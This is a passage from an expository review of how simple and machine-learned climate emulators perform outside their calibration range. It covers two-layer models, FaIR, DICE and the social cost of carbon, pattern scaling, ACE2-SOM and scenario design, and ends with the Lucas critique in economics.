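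Adding a third layer allows another time scale, which improved the fit to the quadrupling experiment between years 10 and 40, when warming slows sharply. Over the historical period, however, the two-layer version had smaller errors for three of the eight climate models. The three-layer version was also too warm after 2000 for three of them. A better fit to one sudden change did not reliably improve predictions of a century in which several forcings changed at different speeds.

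Some of the error may come from the forcing estimates. If the estimated forcing for quadrupled carbon dioxide is too low, calibration makes the emulator too sensitive to each unit of forcing. It will then overpredict historical warming unless the estimate of historical forcing is too low by a similar proportion. Jackson and colleagues think the carbon dioxide estimate may be too low, because correcting for land warming in the experiments that measure forcing raises it.

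### Errors from greenhouse gases and aerosols

The historical temperature record combines warming from greenhouse gases with cooling from aerosols. Jackson and colleagues also ran the emulator for each of the CMIP experiments that apply these influences separately. Most of the error came from the response to greenhouse gases, even though the calibration experiment had changed a greenhouse gas. Greenhouse gases supply the largest forcing, so the same percentage error produces a larger absolute error for them.

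For HadGEM3-GC31-LL and IPSL-CM6A-LR, the emulator overestimated the warming from greenhouse gases. Errors in its response to aerosols partly offset this excess warming, which hid some of it in the combined historical run. For NorESM2-LM, aerosols were the largest source of error. Errors in the response to volcanoes and other natural influences were small.

This kind of cancellation depends on the mix of causes. If an emulator overestimates greenhouse warming by 0.3 °C and aerosol cooling by 0.2 °C, its total error is only 0.1 °C. But if aerosol emissions then fall to almost nothing while greenhouse gases remain, most of the 0.3 °C error will appear in the total. Many scenarios for this century include such a change, so matching the historical total closely is weaker evidence that an emulator will be accurate in them than matching each part closely.

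### Fitting the past and predicting the rest of the century

The choice of calibration data might have caused the poor results, so Jackson and colleagues adjusted λ and ε to minimise the temperature error over various periods. They left C, C₀ and γ unchanged because temperature was less sensitive to them. Fitting to the historical simulations reduced the historical error for every climate model, with the greatest improvement after 1980.

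The test for the future used SSP2-4.5, an intermediate-emissions scenario. With the parameters from the quadrupling experiment, the emulator's errors grew during the twenty-first century. The parameters fitted to 1850–2014 gave close agreement up to 2014, but the errors grew afterwards. Errors in this scenario could exceed 0.5 °C, compared with warming of about 3.6 °C by the end of the century in IPSL-CM6A-LR.

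Extending the calibration to 2040 improved the match up to 2040, but not always beyond it. Calibrating on 1850–2100, or on 2015–2100 alone, produced close agreement for all the climate models. The two-layer equations can therefore follow the full temperature curve with the right λ and ε. But users normally don't have the later part of that curve, since they use the emulator to predict it.

Even the parameters fitted to the whole period were specific to their scenario. Jackson and colleagues applied the values fitted to SSP2-4.5 to versions of that scenario with only greenhouse gases or only aerosols, and the errors were larger than with parameters fitted to each version. They found similar problems in SSP1-1.9, a scenario of rapid emission cuts. Close agreement throughout 1850–2100 required a separate calibration for each forcing scenario.

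### The trade-off between feedback and ocean efficacy

Jackson and colleagues found a near-linear trade-off between λ and ε. They could change one parameter and adjust the other to compensate, with almost no change in the warming curve, so the two parameters are weakly identifiable.

Nayak and colleagues derive the reason from the first equation. The upper layer adjusts within a few years, so C dT/dt is small on longer time scales. The deep ocean has warmed little so far, so T₀ is also close to zero. The equation then reduces to

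T ≈ F / (εγ − λ)

Historical temperatures can therefore determine the combination εγ − λ but not λ and ε separately. With γ = 0.73, the pair λ = −1.06 and ε = 1 gives 1.79. The pair λ = −0.70 and ε = 1.5 gives 1.80, so it predicts almost the same warming while the deep ocean is still cold. As the deep ocean warms, the efficacy term shrinks and λ alone determines the final warming. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a forcing of 3.45 watts per square metre, the first pair gives 3.3 °C and the second 4.9 °C.

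A longer record would help because it would include more deep-ocean warming. More precise measurements of the present surface temperature would help much less, because the two pairs predict nearly the same value.

### Accurate temperatures with the wrong energy imbalance

For HadGEM3-GC31-LL, adjusting λ and ε made the emulator's temperatures more accurate but its energy imbalance less accurate. Jackson and colleagues had fixed C, C₀ and γ. With those values fixed, the surface temperature path determines the deep-ocean temperature through the second equation, and therefore the heat gained by the two layers. Their adjustment could change the imbalance only by changing the surface temperature, so it could not correct both the temperature and the imbalance.

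One remedy is to calibrate on temperature and energy imbalance together. In initial attempts by Jackson and colleagues, this made the simulated historical temperatures substantially less accurate. With these settings, the two-layer model apparently could not match both outputs at once, which is a sign of structural error. Errors in the imbalance also matter for prediction, because heat entering the ocean now affects later warming and sea level.

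### Why the feedback changes

The two-layer model represents the feedback with the constant λ and a correction that depends on deep-ocean warming. In detailed climate models, the feedback also changes for other reasons.

The feedback parameter λ can change because the strength of some feedbacks depends on how warm the planet already is. It also depends on the spatial pattern of the warming. Clouds and other local conditions affect heat loss to space, so the same global average temperature can go with different amounts of outgoing heat. Nayak and colleagues attribute much of the change in detailed models to the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, which warm late and then speed up relative to the global average. As they speed up, the planet loses less additional heat per degree of warming, and λ moves towards zero.

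Aerosols and volcanic eruptions also produce their own patterns because they affect some regions more than others, and natural variability can shift the pattern for decades. The parameter ε was designed for an ocean slowly approaching equilibrium under constant or steadily rising carbon dioxide. It can represent how the feedback gradually weakens under those conditions, but not changes over a few decades.

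The size of the limitation follows from the model's effective feedback, which is

λ − (ε − 1)γ(1 − T₀/T)

Only the ratio T₀/T varies with time, and it stays small until 2100. The factor in front of the bracket is also small when ε is close to 1. Nayak and colleagues found that this kept the emulator's feedback nearly constant, while the feedback in all four of their detailed models weakened over time.

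Jackson and colleagues suggest giving aerosols a separate efficacy and letting the feedback vary with the pattern of sea surface temperature. The second change would require a rule that predicts the pattern, and researchers would first have to separate the pattern's forced changes from natural variability.

### Where emulators did well

In the tests by Jackson and colleagues, errors in emulating individual climate models partly cancelled when the emulations were averaged. The average usually had a small error, except when the calibration used only the years 1850–2014. It was also generally more accurate than a single emulation driven by the average forcing. Emulators are therefore more reliable for estimating the average of a group of climate models than for estimating what a particular model would do. Averaging would not remove an error that all the emulators share, such as a feedback that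 stays too strong.

A simpler method, the step-response emulator, often performed better than the two-layer model. It takes the warming curve from the quadrupling experiment and divides it by the forcing, then treats a scenario as a series of small yearly steps and adds up the scaled curves. In most historical comparisons its errors were similar to or smaller than the two-layer model's, and it typically did better on future scenarios too. Jackson and colleagues think its treatment of the feedback may be responsible. The measured curve already contains the changes in feedback that followed the quadrupling, so the method does not need an equation for them. Its response to aerosols was very similar to the two-layer model's, which suggests that reusing the carbon dioxide curve does not solve the problem of scenarios whose mix of causes differs from the experiment's.

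*Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project Phase 1* (Nicholls, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest comparison, covering fifteen simple models. Some calculate only a global temperature from a given forcing. The most elaborate, MAGICC, tracks 43 greenhouse gases and divides the ocean in each hemisphere into 50 layers. All the models reproduced the warming of about 1 °C since pre-industrial times. In various experiments, simple models also matched the temperatures of detailed ones with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.2 °C.

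An average error of 0.2 °C is small enough for comparing scenarios that end several degrees apart, but it matters more when the difference is small. Nicholls and colleagues found that the newer of two high-emission scenarios meant to have the same forcing in 2100 led to about 0.23 °C more warming, a difference close to the size of the error. Because the error is averaged over a whole run, it can be larger in particular decades, which is consistent with the peaks that Jackson and colleagues reported. They also report that many emulators in the project's second phase did not reliably reproduce high-emission scenarios.

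### The emulator in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment

The IPCC's sixth report used FaIR version 1.6.2 extensively, including to project global warming. That version's temperature component had two layers, whereas the later calibration to 49 climate models used three. The IPCC calibrated version 1.6.2 to observed warming and ocean heat uptake, and to the assessed range of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Nayak and colleagues tested how well the two-layer component extrapolates under a similar procedure, replacing the real world with climate models whose future was already known.

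They used four detailed models, each with between 5 and 50 runs that differed only in natural variability. For each run they drew 1,000 sets of parameters and supplied the emulator with the forcing from that detailed model. They kept a set if it satisfied

√[(δT/σ_T)² + (δN/σ_N)²] < 1.65

Here δT and δN are the emulator's errors in surface warming and ocean heat uptake, averaged over 2000–2020. The two σ terms are the natural variation of those quantities between runs. The threshold of 1.65 corresponds to 90% confidence.

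With the surviving parameter sets, the emulator's average warming for 2080–2100 under SSP2-4.5 was close to that of three of the four detailed models. For the fourth, IPSL-CM6A-LR, the emulator gave 3.2 °C and the detailed model 3.6 °C. This result is more favourable to historical calibration than that of Jackson and colleagues, who minimised the temperature error from 1850 to 2014 without requiring the correct ocean heat uptake. When Nayak and colleagues used parameters from the quadrupling experiment, the emulator was substantially too warm for three of the four models.

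The individual projections were much less reliable than their average. Only 36% of the surviving parameter sets for the Japanese model MIROC6 ended the century within that model's own range, and only 12% did so for HadGEM3-GC31-LL. Each parameter set used the detailed model's own forcing and had already closely matched recent warming and heat uptake. The wide spread therefore arises mainly because two decades of data cannot determine some quantities, especially the separate values of λ and ε. The IPCC's ensemble was also constrained by the assessed sensitivity range, so these percentages do not apply directly to its projections.

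Nayak and colleagues also examined whether the accurate averages had the right causes. They defined κ = N/T as the efficiency of ocean heat uptake, which leads to

T = F / (κ − λ)

where λ is now the overall feedback at a given time. For HadGEM3-GC31-LL, the emulator's average warming was accurate. Replacing its feedback with the detailed model's lowered the warming by 0.19 °C, and replacing its heat uptake efficiency instead raised it by 0.14 °C. The original agreement depended on two errors that nearly cancelled. For MIROC6 and the Canadian model CanESM5, both quantities were about right. In the case of MIROC6, most of the change in feedback had occurred before 2000, so a constant value worked well afterwards.

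Calibrating on 1980–2000 instead of 2000–2020 gave poorer projections with a wider spread. The feedback in the detailed models was unusually strong in the earlier period, perhaps because of aerosols and volcanic eruptions, and the emulator kept it that strong through 2100.

A similar error could affect projections calibrated on the real climate. Observed sea surface temperatures in recent decades have followed a pattern that favours strong heat loss to space, and climate models do not reproduce this pattern well. To imitate these conditions, Nayak and colleagues calibrated the emulator on each detailed model's run with the strongest historical feedback. The emulator then substantially underestimated end-of-century warming in all four cases. Emulators calibrated on the historical record may have the same bias if the observed pattern changes to one with a weaker feedback, but nobody yet knows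 how the pattern will evolve.

### DICE and the timing of warming

Errors in an emulator can also affect policy advice. DICE, developed by the economist William Nordhaus, combines a small climate model with a model of the world economy. The United States and other governments have used it to calculate the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne. In the model's optimal policy, the carbon price equals this cost.

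Dietz, Rezai and colleagues (2021), in *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?*, examined climate modules in economic models, including the one in the 2016 version of DICE. Their main test simulated a sudden release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon into today's atmosphere, roughly ten years of fossil fuel emissions. In DICE and other common modules, warming took longer to follow the release than in detailed climate models. Dietz and colleagues found that such a delay makes the optimal carbon price too low and too sensitive to the discount rate, the rate at which the model reduces the value of future damage.

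A pulse of emissions tests the carbon cycle and temperature equations together. Folini and colleagues tested the two separately and found unsuitable parameters in both. The coefficients they list imply that the 2016 version leaves about 60% of a carbon pulse in the atmosphere after 100 years. Their recalibrated version leaves about 43%. The detailed models they considered leave between about 30% and 55%, so the 2016 version is outside that range.

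Folini and colleagues used the quadrupling experiment for the temperature equations. DICE has the same equations as the two-layer model, but without the efficacy term. The table shows the warming from the original coefficients and from those recalibrated to the average of the CMIP models.

| Years after the quadrupling | DICE-2016 (°C) | Recalibrated version (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
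| 20 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Final value | 6.2 | 6.5 |

The final temperatures differ by only 0.3 °C, so checking climate sensitivity alone would have revealed little. The main error was in the timing of the fast part of the response, which had a time scale of 40 years in DICE and 4 years in the CMIP average.

This error was hard to see when carbon dioxide rose gradually, by 1% a year, because DICE-2016 stayed within the range of the detailed models. A gradual rise is equivalent to many small steps of different ages. DICE responds too weakly to steps from the previous 50 years and too strongly to older ones. By year 140, when the concentration has quadrupled, the two errors nearly cancel and both sets of coefficients give about 4.3 °C.

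DICE's carbon cycle and temperature errors offset each other in scenarios without climate policy. The model kept too much carbon dioxide in the atmosphere but warmed too slowly in response, so its temperatures stayed within the range of the detailed models. Under strong emission cuts, the errors no longer offset each other, and DICE was far too warm by 2100.

DICE underestimates damage in the near future and overestimates it later, so the effect of these errors on the social cost of carbon depends on the discount rate. Folini and colleagues calculated this cost for 2020 under a high-emission scenario, using a discount factor that also allows for economic growth. At a factor of 0.96 per year, DICE-2016 gave a cost about 20% lower than the recalibrated version. At 0.97 the two costs were very similar, and at 0.99, where distant damage counts for much more, the DICE-2016 cost was about 30% higher.

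In the full economic model with its original settings, the two versions therefore recommended almost the same carbon price. Dietz and colleagues concluded instead that a long delay makes the price too low. The results differ because the excess carbon dioxide in DICE partly offsets the effect of the delay, by an amount that depends on the discount rate. Both teams agree that the delay makes the price too sensitive to that rate.

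The two versions produced similar prices but very different warming. Under the optimal policy, warming exceeded 4 °C in DICE-2016 but levelled off at about 3 °C in the recalibrated version. Ending industrial emissions immediately kept warming below 1.7 °C in the recalibrated version but could not keep it below 2 °C in DICE-2016. A government relying on DICE-2016 would have wrongly concluded that a 2 °C limit was infeasible.

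### Whether DICE needed new equations

Dietz and colleagues recommended replacing the climate modules in economic models, but Folini and colleagues argue that new parameters are enough for DICE. Their evidence is strongest for temperature. With parameters taken only from the quadrupling experiment, the recalibrated equations followed the CMIP average in every scenario tested, including one with carbon dioxide concentrations falling after 2050. Jackson and colleagues likewise found small errors for averages over several models. However, Folini and colleagues judged the match by eye and assumed that all other influences together add 30% to the forcing from carbon dioxide.

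The case for keeping the carbon cycle is weaker. Its equations are linear, so the same fraction of a pulse remains in the atmosphere whether the pulse is 100 billion or 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon. In detailed models, the fraction increases with the size of the pulse because the ocean and land become less able to absorb carbon. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, cite a comparison in which about 30% of the smaller pulse and 70% of the larger one remained after 100 years. A linear model cannot reproduce both results, whatever its parameters. The recalibrated version also gave carbon dioxide concentrations that were too high under strong emission cuts and too low by 2100 under high emissions.

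For the 2023 version of DICE, Barrage and Nordhaus adopted a carbon cycle based on FaIR, in which carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer as total emissions grow. They also adjusted the temperature parameters to match both the final and the transient warming assessed by the IPCC. The new carbon cycle closely follows historical concentrations and the response to small pulses, but it still reproduces the detailed models poorly for a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes.

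## Statistical and machine-learned climate emulators under new scenarios

The tests so far mainly concerned annual global mean temperature. People who plan for heat, floods or harvests need local predictions, which statistical emulators provide. Pattern scaling and response functions are two of the most common kinds, and they differ in how they account for past forcing.

### Pattern scaling and response functions

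Pattern scaling predicts the warming at place x in year t as

T(x, t) = a(x) · T̄(t)

where T̄(t) is the global mean warming and a(x) is the fixed factor for that place, which the modeller finds by least squares. Some versions add detail, such as the separate line for each calendar month in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*. Even then, a given global temperature always produces the same local temperatures, whatever happened before.

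A response function keeps track of the past. It predicts

T(x, t) = Σ R(x, s) · F(t − s), summed over s = 0, 1, 2, …, t

where F(t − s) is the radiative forcing s years ago. R(x, s) is the warming that remains at place x, s years after one year of forcing at 1 watt per square metre. The step-response emulator that Jackson and colleagues tested on global temperature uses the same idea.

The difference matters most in an overshoot scenario, where warming rises and then falls. In the thesis *On the theory and optimal design of emulators for climate impact assessment*, Womack (2026) found that overshoot pathways bring substantially more cumulative heat stress than pathways that stabilise at a similar end-of-century outcome.

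An imaginary planet, half land and half ocean, shows how pattern scaling goes wrong. The land adjusts to a change in forcing with a time scale of 5 years, and the ocean with a time scale of 100 years. No heat passes between them, and each eventually warms by 1 °C for each watt per square metre of forcing. A modeller calibrates pattern scaling on a run in which the forcing grows exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 50 years. Throughout that run the land warms 2.7 times as much as the ocean, which gives scaling factors of 1.46 for land and 0.54 for ocean.

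In the new scenario, the forcing rises steadily from zero to 4 watts per square metre over a century and falls steadily back to zero over the next. The table compares the true warming with the predictions of pattern scaling, which receives the correct global mean. All values are in °C.

| Year | Global mean | Land, true | Land, predicted | Ocean, true | Ocean, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
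| 42 (forcing rising) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 100 (peak forcing) | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 200 (forcing back at zero) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The global mean is the same in years 42 and 200, so pattern scaling predicts the same temperatures for both. By year 200 the land has cooled almost completely while the ocean is still warm, and both predictions are wrong by 1.1 °C. No choice of scaling factors could fit both years, so the error is structural.

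The correct response functions give the right answer in every year. One year of forcing at 1 watt warms this ocean by about 0.01 °C, and 37% of that warming remains a century later, so the sum for year 200 still includes warming from the high forcing of year 100. On land, the effect of a pulse disappears within a few decades.

But the modeller has to find the response functions first, and the exponential run can't determine them. An ocean that adjusted in 5 years and eventually warmed by only 0.37 °C per watt would have warmed by exactly the same amount throughout that run. With this response function, the prediction for the ocean in year 200 would be 0.07 °C instead of 1.6 °C.

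Womack and colleagues derive the error of pattern scaling for a general linear climate. They write the pattern as a multiple of the forcing, calibrate it on forcing that grows by a factor of e every τ years, and define E as the true temperature minus the prediction. The error then follows

dE/dt = K E + a(x) [F/τ − dF/dt]

where K describes how the climate adjusts by itself. The bracket is zero only if the new forcing grows at the same proportional rate as the old. When forcing levels off, dF/dt is zero and the first term in the bracket remains. When forcing falls, dF/dt is negative, so the second term adds to the first.

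### Six techniques on small test systems

Womack and colleagues also compared six emulation techniques on small systems, each designed to produce a particular source of error:

- For memory, they used three connected boxes representing land, low-latitude ocean and high-latitude ocean. The last has the heat capacity of 1,500 metres of water, against 5 metres for land.
- For hidden variables, they used an atmosphere and an ocean but showed the emulators only the atmosphere.
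- For noise, they added random fluctuations to the three boxes, with a size of 0.117 °C taken from three climate models.
- For nonlinearity, they used a modified Lorenz system, a small chaotic model of convection, with an added cubic term.

Each emulator was trained on one of four forcing paths (a sudden rise, exponential growth, a rise that levels off, and an overshoot) and tested on the other three. The error is the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the mean of the predicted quantity.

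Three of the techniques are different ways to estimate a response function. The most direct runs two groups of simulations that differ only in a small push of size δ at the start, then calculates

R(t) = (average of pushed runs − average of unpushed runs) / δ

This procedure uses the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, a result from statistical physics about how systems respond to small disturbances. Deconvolution instead calculates the response function from an existing run, and modal fitting assumes that this function is a sum of decaying exponentials. The remaining two techniques, dynamic mode decomposition and its extended version, fit a rule that takes the system from one time step to the next.

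| Technique | Results |
|---|---|
| Pattern scaling | Highest error in every combination of training and test path for the three boxes; averaging more noisy runs made no difference |
| Response function from pushed runs | Errors of 0.5% to 1.3% for the three boxes; unaffected by the hidden ocean; needed a very large number of runs in the Lorenz system |
| Deconvolution | Coped best with the hidden ocean among the methods that learn from existing runs; errors above 10¹⁰ with noisy data unless the fit penalised large values |
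| Modal fitting | Most accurate after training on the sudden rise; poor after training on exponential growth |
| Dynamic mode decomposition | Errors of at most 5.8% for the three boxes; some errors grew by several orders of magnitude when the ocean was hidden |
| Extended version | Same results as the basic version for the three boxes; slightly better in the Lorenz system |

Accuracy depended on the training path as well as the technique. Deconvolution and modal fitting both predicted poorly after training on exponential growth because, as on the imaginary planet, the run contains only one effective time scale. The 5.8% error also came from training on exponential growth and testing on a sudden rise.

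Because the Lorenz system is chaotic, estimating its response function from perturbed simulations took many runs. The estimate from 5,000 runs differed by 166% from the estimate from 50,000, and the estimate from 500 runs differed by 546%. Pattern scaling, which smooths the data heavily, was not the worst method for this system.

Toy systems are useful for finding out why a method fails. Their equations are known, so the errors of pattern scaling on the noise-free boxes cannot come from poor data. Toy systems are less useful for ranking methods. The three box systems are linear, and an accurate response function gives the exact solution for a linear system, so the response function was almost guaranteed to succeed on them.

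The sizes of the errors also don't carry over to full climate models. The three boxes have strong memory effects, and Womack and colleagues note that pattern scaling does better in most standard scenarios. Bouabid and colleagues (2026) report evidence from a full Earth system model that end-of-century emulation errors under overshoot stay largely within natural variability. Estimating regional response functions with pushed runs would probably take too much computation in a full model, because every region would need a separate set of simulations.

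### A learned atmosphere under more carbon dioxide

Machine-learned emulators can represent much more complicated relationships than a fixed factor can, but they also depend on the range of their training data. In an early demonstration, O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) trained a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, to replace the moist convection calculation in an idealised climate model. When they trained the forest only on the control climate, the climate model did not reproduce the change to a warmer climate. Training on both climates solved the problem. Training on the warm climate alone also worked, because its middle latitudes provided examples similar to the tropics of the cooler climate.

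In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) tested a learned emulator of the whole atmosphere. It predicts the weather six hours ahead, then starts again from its own prediction, and repeats this for years of simulated time. A simple physical model represents the ocean as a single layer of water. The training data came from a detailed atmospheric model and covered 40 years at each of three carbon dioxide levels (the 1997 concentration, twice that and four times that), after the climate had settled at that level. The emulator ran about 100 times faster than the detailed model.

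At three times the 1997 concentration, a level absent from the training data, the emulator's error in average surface temperature was 74% smaller than that of a coarser version of the physical model, and its error in average precipitation was 70% smaller. This was interpolation, since the new level lay between two training levels and the climate had again settled.

Clark and colleagues then raised carbon dioxide by 2% a year for 70 years, quadrupling it. The emulator followed the trends in surface temperature and precipitation well. In the stratosphere, however, its temperature and water content jumped in two separate years, while in the detailed model temperature fell steadily and water content barely changed. Clark and colleagues suspect that the emulator had learned which stratospheric conditions go with each carbon dioxide level, rather than how the stratosphere changes over six hours.

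Abruptly quadrupling carbon dioxide caused larger errors. The emulated atmosphere moved almost immediately to the conditions of a climate that had settled at the quadrupled level, gaining heat and moisture without a matching supply of energy through its top or bottom. The ocean warmed at a realistic rate, but only because large errors in several heat flows nearly cancelled.

Every carbon dioxide level in these tests was within the range of the training data, but the imbalance between the carbon dioxide and the rest of the climate was new. In the training data, more carbon dioxide always came with a warmer surface, so the emulator could not separate their effects. Clark and colleagues confirmed this by changing the carbon dioxide while holding the atmosphere and surface fixed. The heat radiated upwards by the surface depends on surface temperature, so it should have stayed the same, but it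 changed in the emulator.

Training on the run with gradually rising carbon dioxide made the stratospheric jumps rarer and smaller but did not eliminate them, and the emulator performed no better after an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The gradual run contains many more carbon dioxide levels, but carbon dioxide and temperature still rise together in it.

### Present statistics and the response to a push

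Many learned emulators are trained only on present or past climate, and developers often judge them by how well they reproduce its averages and variability. This does not show whether an emulator responds correctly to a disturbance. In principle, the fluctuation-dissipation theorem lets researchers calculate the response to a small disturbance using only natural fluctuations. Hassanzadeh and Kuang (2016), in *The linear response function of an idealized atmosphere. Part 2*, tried this on a simplified atmosphere whose true response they had already measured, and the method performed poorly in some cases. Reducing the data to a few leading patterns, a common practice, was a significant source of error.

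In *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, Falasca (2025) examined the same question for neural networks. The test system had three interacting variables and random noise, and the training run was long enough that a lack of data could not explain a failure. When given all three variables, the network reproduced the system's normal behaviour and its response to forcing. A linear model fitted to the same data approximated the average response but could not represent any change in the variance.

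Falasca next made two of the variables much faster than the third and trained networks on the slow variable alone. The data for real emulators also leave out many fast and small-scale processes. One network represented the missing variables as noise of constant strength, and the other as noise whose strength depended on the state of the system. The second network reproduced the slow variable's usual distribution much better, but its response to a push still faded too slowly. The two networks had almost the same average response, so testing only the averages would have missed the first network's failure to reproduce the change in variance.

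Averaging the data over ten time steps before training removed much of the problem. The network with variable noise then closely matched the size of the variance response. The fast variables had left traces in the slow one that lasted longer than a single step, and averaging smoothed most of them out. This remedy requires knowing which variable is slow, and that is much harder to decide in the real climate, where time scales overlap.

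Falasca also describes a test by Van Loon and colleagues of ACE2, the emulator behind ACE2-SOM. They used a version trained on a reconstruction of past weather, warmed the sea surface one region at a time, and measured the change in the planet's energy balance. The emulator got the size of these effects wrong. Because the same effects make climate feedback depend on the pattern of warming, the emulator may also mispredict how the feedback will change. Later work addressed this particular failure, but Falasca argues that building a general-purpose emulator with reliable responses remains difficult.

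### When linear regression beats deep learning

More flexible emulators are not always more accurate, even within the fitted range. Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, compared pattern scaling with several learned emulators on ClimateBench, a standard set of tests. Their version of pattern scaling uses one straight line to predict global temperature from cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and further lines to predict each local variable from global temperature. It has about 28,000 parameters, compared with 108 million for ClimaX, the leading deep-learning emulator.

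The table gives normalised errors in the maps of average climate for 2080–2100.

| Variable | Pattern scaling | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|
| Surface temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Precipitation | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Heavy precipitation (90th percentile) | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| Difference between daily high and low temperature | 8.02 | 6.69 |

The result for precipitation was surprising because local rainfall does not change linearly with global temperature. ClimateBench averages only three runs per scenario, which leaves much natural variability in the data. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that the neural networks were fitting this variability, so they repeated the comparison with a smaller neural network and up to 50 runs per scenario from another climate model.

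Pattern scaling predicted temperature more accurately than the network at every number of runs. With all 50, its error was 0.099 °C, compared with 0.135 °C for the network. For precipitation, pattern scaling was more accurate only with fewer than about six runs. With all 50, the network's error was slightly lower, at 0.0748 millimetres a day compared with 0.0785 for pattern scaling.

A second experiment, on artificial data, explained the change. With few runs, the neural network fitted slow natural fluctuations as if they were effects of emissions, so its predictions varied greatly from one sample to another. The straight line was not flexible enough to fit the fluctuations. Its error came mostly from having the wrong shape, and more data did not reduce that error.

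This comparison is consistent with the failure of pattern scaling under overshoot. Emissions in the test scenario fell between those of the lower- and higher-emission training scenarios, so a method with the wrong form could still interpolate well. The comparison may also understate what neural networks can do, because Lütjens and colleagues kept the network's original settings instead of tuning them to the new data.

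### Designing the training scenario

The training data were an important part of the problem in several of these tests, which suggests choosing them more carefully. Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, kept the emulator simple, using a small neural network that predicts temperature from emissions, and let a computer design the scenario on which to train it. The procedure has four steps:

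1. Start with any path of emissions, calculate the resulting temperatures with a simple climate model based on FaIR, and train the emulator on them.
2. Test the emulator on a fixed set of target scenarios.
3. Calculate how a small change in each year's training emissions would affect the test error.
4. Change the emissions in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat.

In symbols, the procedure looks for

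U* = argmin over U of L(θ(U), D)

where U is the training path, θ(U) is the emulator's parameters after training on that path, D is the set of target scenarios and L is the error on them. Step 3 requires a climate model that the computer can differentiate, which is why the design uses a simple model.

The comparison emulator learned from six standard scenarios prepared for CMIP's seventh phase. With carbon dioxide as the only influence, one designed scenario reduced the average error by 43–53% when its targets included all the main sets of scenarios. Some of this gain was to be expected because many of the test scenarios were also design targets. But a scenario designed only for the six standard ones still reduced the average error by 37–46%.

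In the standard scenarios, carbon dioxide, methane and the other influences tend to rise and fall together, so an emulator can match the total warming without learning the effect of each. The comparison emulator, for example, overestimated the cooling from sulphur. The emulator designed for all the targets separated the influences much better, although it was never trained on a run with only one of them.

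Womack and colleagues then tested the designed scenarios, for carbon dioxide alone, in a more detailed model that calculates temperature by latitude. On a second set of standard scenarios, an emulator trained on one designed scenario had 27% lower error than one trained on the six standard scenarios, and training on two designed scenarios lowered the error by 33%. The one-scenario result depended on the emissions path from which the design began. Starting from constant emissions produced a scenario with only a short period of net carbon dioxide removal, and the emulator trained on it did poorly on overshoot scenarios. Starting from a wave produced a better training scenario, with long periods of falling and negative emissions.

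In the terms used here, most of these gains come from a wider fitted range, although Womack and colleagues describe them as better extrapolation. The designed scenarios contain rapid rises, long declines and unusual mixtures of pollutants, so a new scenario is more likely to resemble something in the training data. In most of the held-out scenarios, each influence stayed within the training range and only the combination was new. A few went beyond the range used in the design, and in one group of these, where carbon dioxide emissions stop, the emulator settled at too low a temperature.

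The choice of targets also limits what an emulator can learn from a designed scenario. The emulator designed only for the six standard scenarios still could not separate the influences of different pollutants. When the targets were only two idealised carbon dioxide experiments, the median error across all the scenario sets was 780% higher than with the standard training data. Whoever designs the training scenario therefore has to anticipate the kinds of scenario that will matter.

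The method also relies on the simple climate model used to design the scenarios. That model differed from the more detailed one by up to 2.5 °C in very warm scenarios where temperatures level off or fall, because it cooled while the detailed model stayed warm. Womack and colleagues have not yet run the designed scenarios in a full climate model. One of their emissions paths swings between removing 46 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and emitting 146 billion, and such extremes could take a full model outside the conditions for which its developers tuned it.

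## Economic and rainfall models when conditions changed

Climate modellers can choose the emissions path on which they train an emulator, but economists and hydrologists usually have only one history to work with. They find out how well a simple model extrapolates when conditions change after it is calibrated. Their models represent an economy or a river catchment directly, rather than imitating a detailed simulator.

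### Inflation, output and expected policy

In the main economic forecasting models of the early 1970s, a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such models could forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for predicting the effects of a policy change. People's decisions depend on the policy they expect, so a relation estimated under one policy shifts when the policy changes. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

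One of Lucas's examples links inflation to output. Sellers work in many separate markets, and each sees only the price of their own good. That price can rise because all prices are rising or because demand for this particular good has grown, and only the second is a reason to produce more. Sellers have to judge from experience how much of a rise has each cause. If relative prices have variance τ², and the general price level has variance σ² around its expected value, the best estimate attributes a share

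θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of any unexpected rise to demand for the good. Suppose that supply grows by β% for each 1% rise in the perceived relative price. Averaged over all markets, output is then above or below its trend by

y = θβ(Δp − π) = −θβπ + θβΔp

where Δp is actual inflation and π is expected inflation. An economist who plots output against inflation will find a line with slope θβ and intercept −θβπ. Both depend on policy. The table uses β = 1 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for relative prices.

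| Policy | Expected inflation | Standard deviation of the general price level (points) | Intercept | Slope | Output at 7% inflation, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | 1 | −1.6 | 0.8 | +4% |
| Higher inflation | 7% | 1 | −5.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Higher and more erratic inflation | 7% | 2 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A government using the old fitted line would conclude that 7% inflation keeps output 4% above trend. Once people expect 7%, the intercept falls and the gain disappears. If inflation also becomes more erratic, the slope falls too, because sellers learn to attribute more of any price rise to general inflation.

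A single year of 7% inflation in the old record would seem to confirm the line, because the inflation would have been a surprise and output would have been 4% above trend. The new policy is outside the fitted range of expected inflation, a variable missing from the data.

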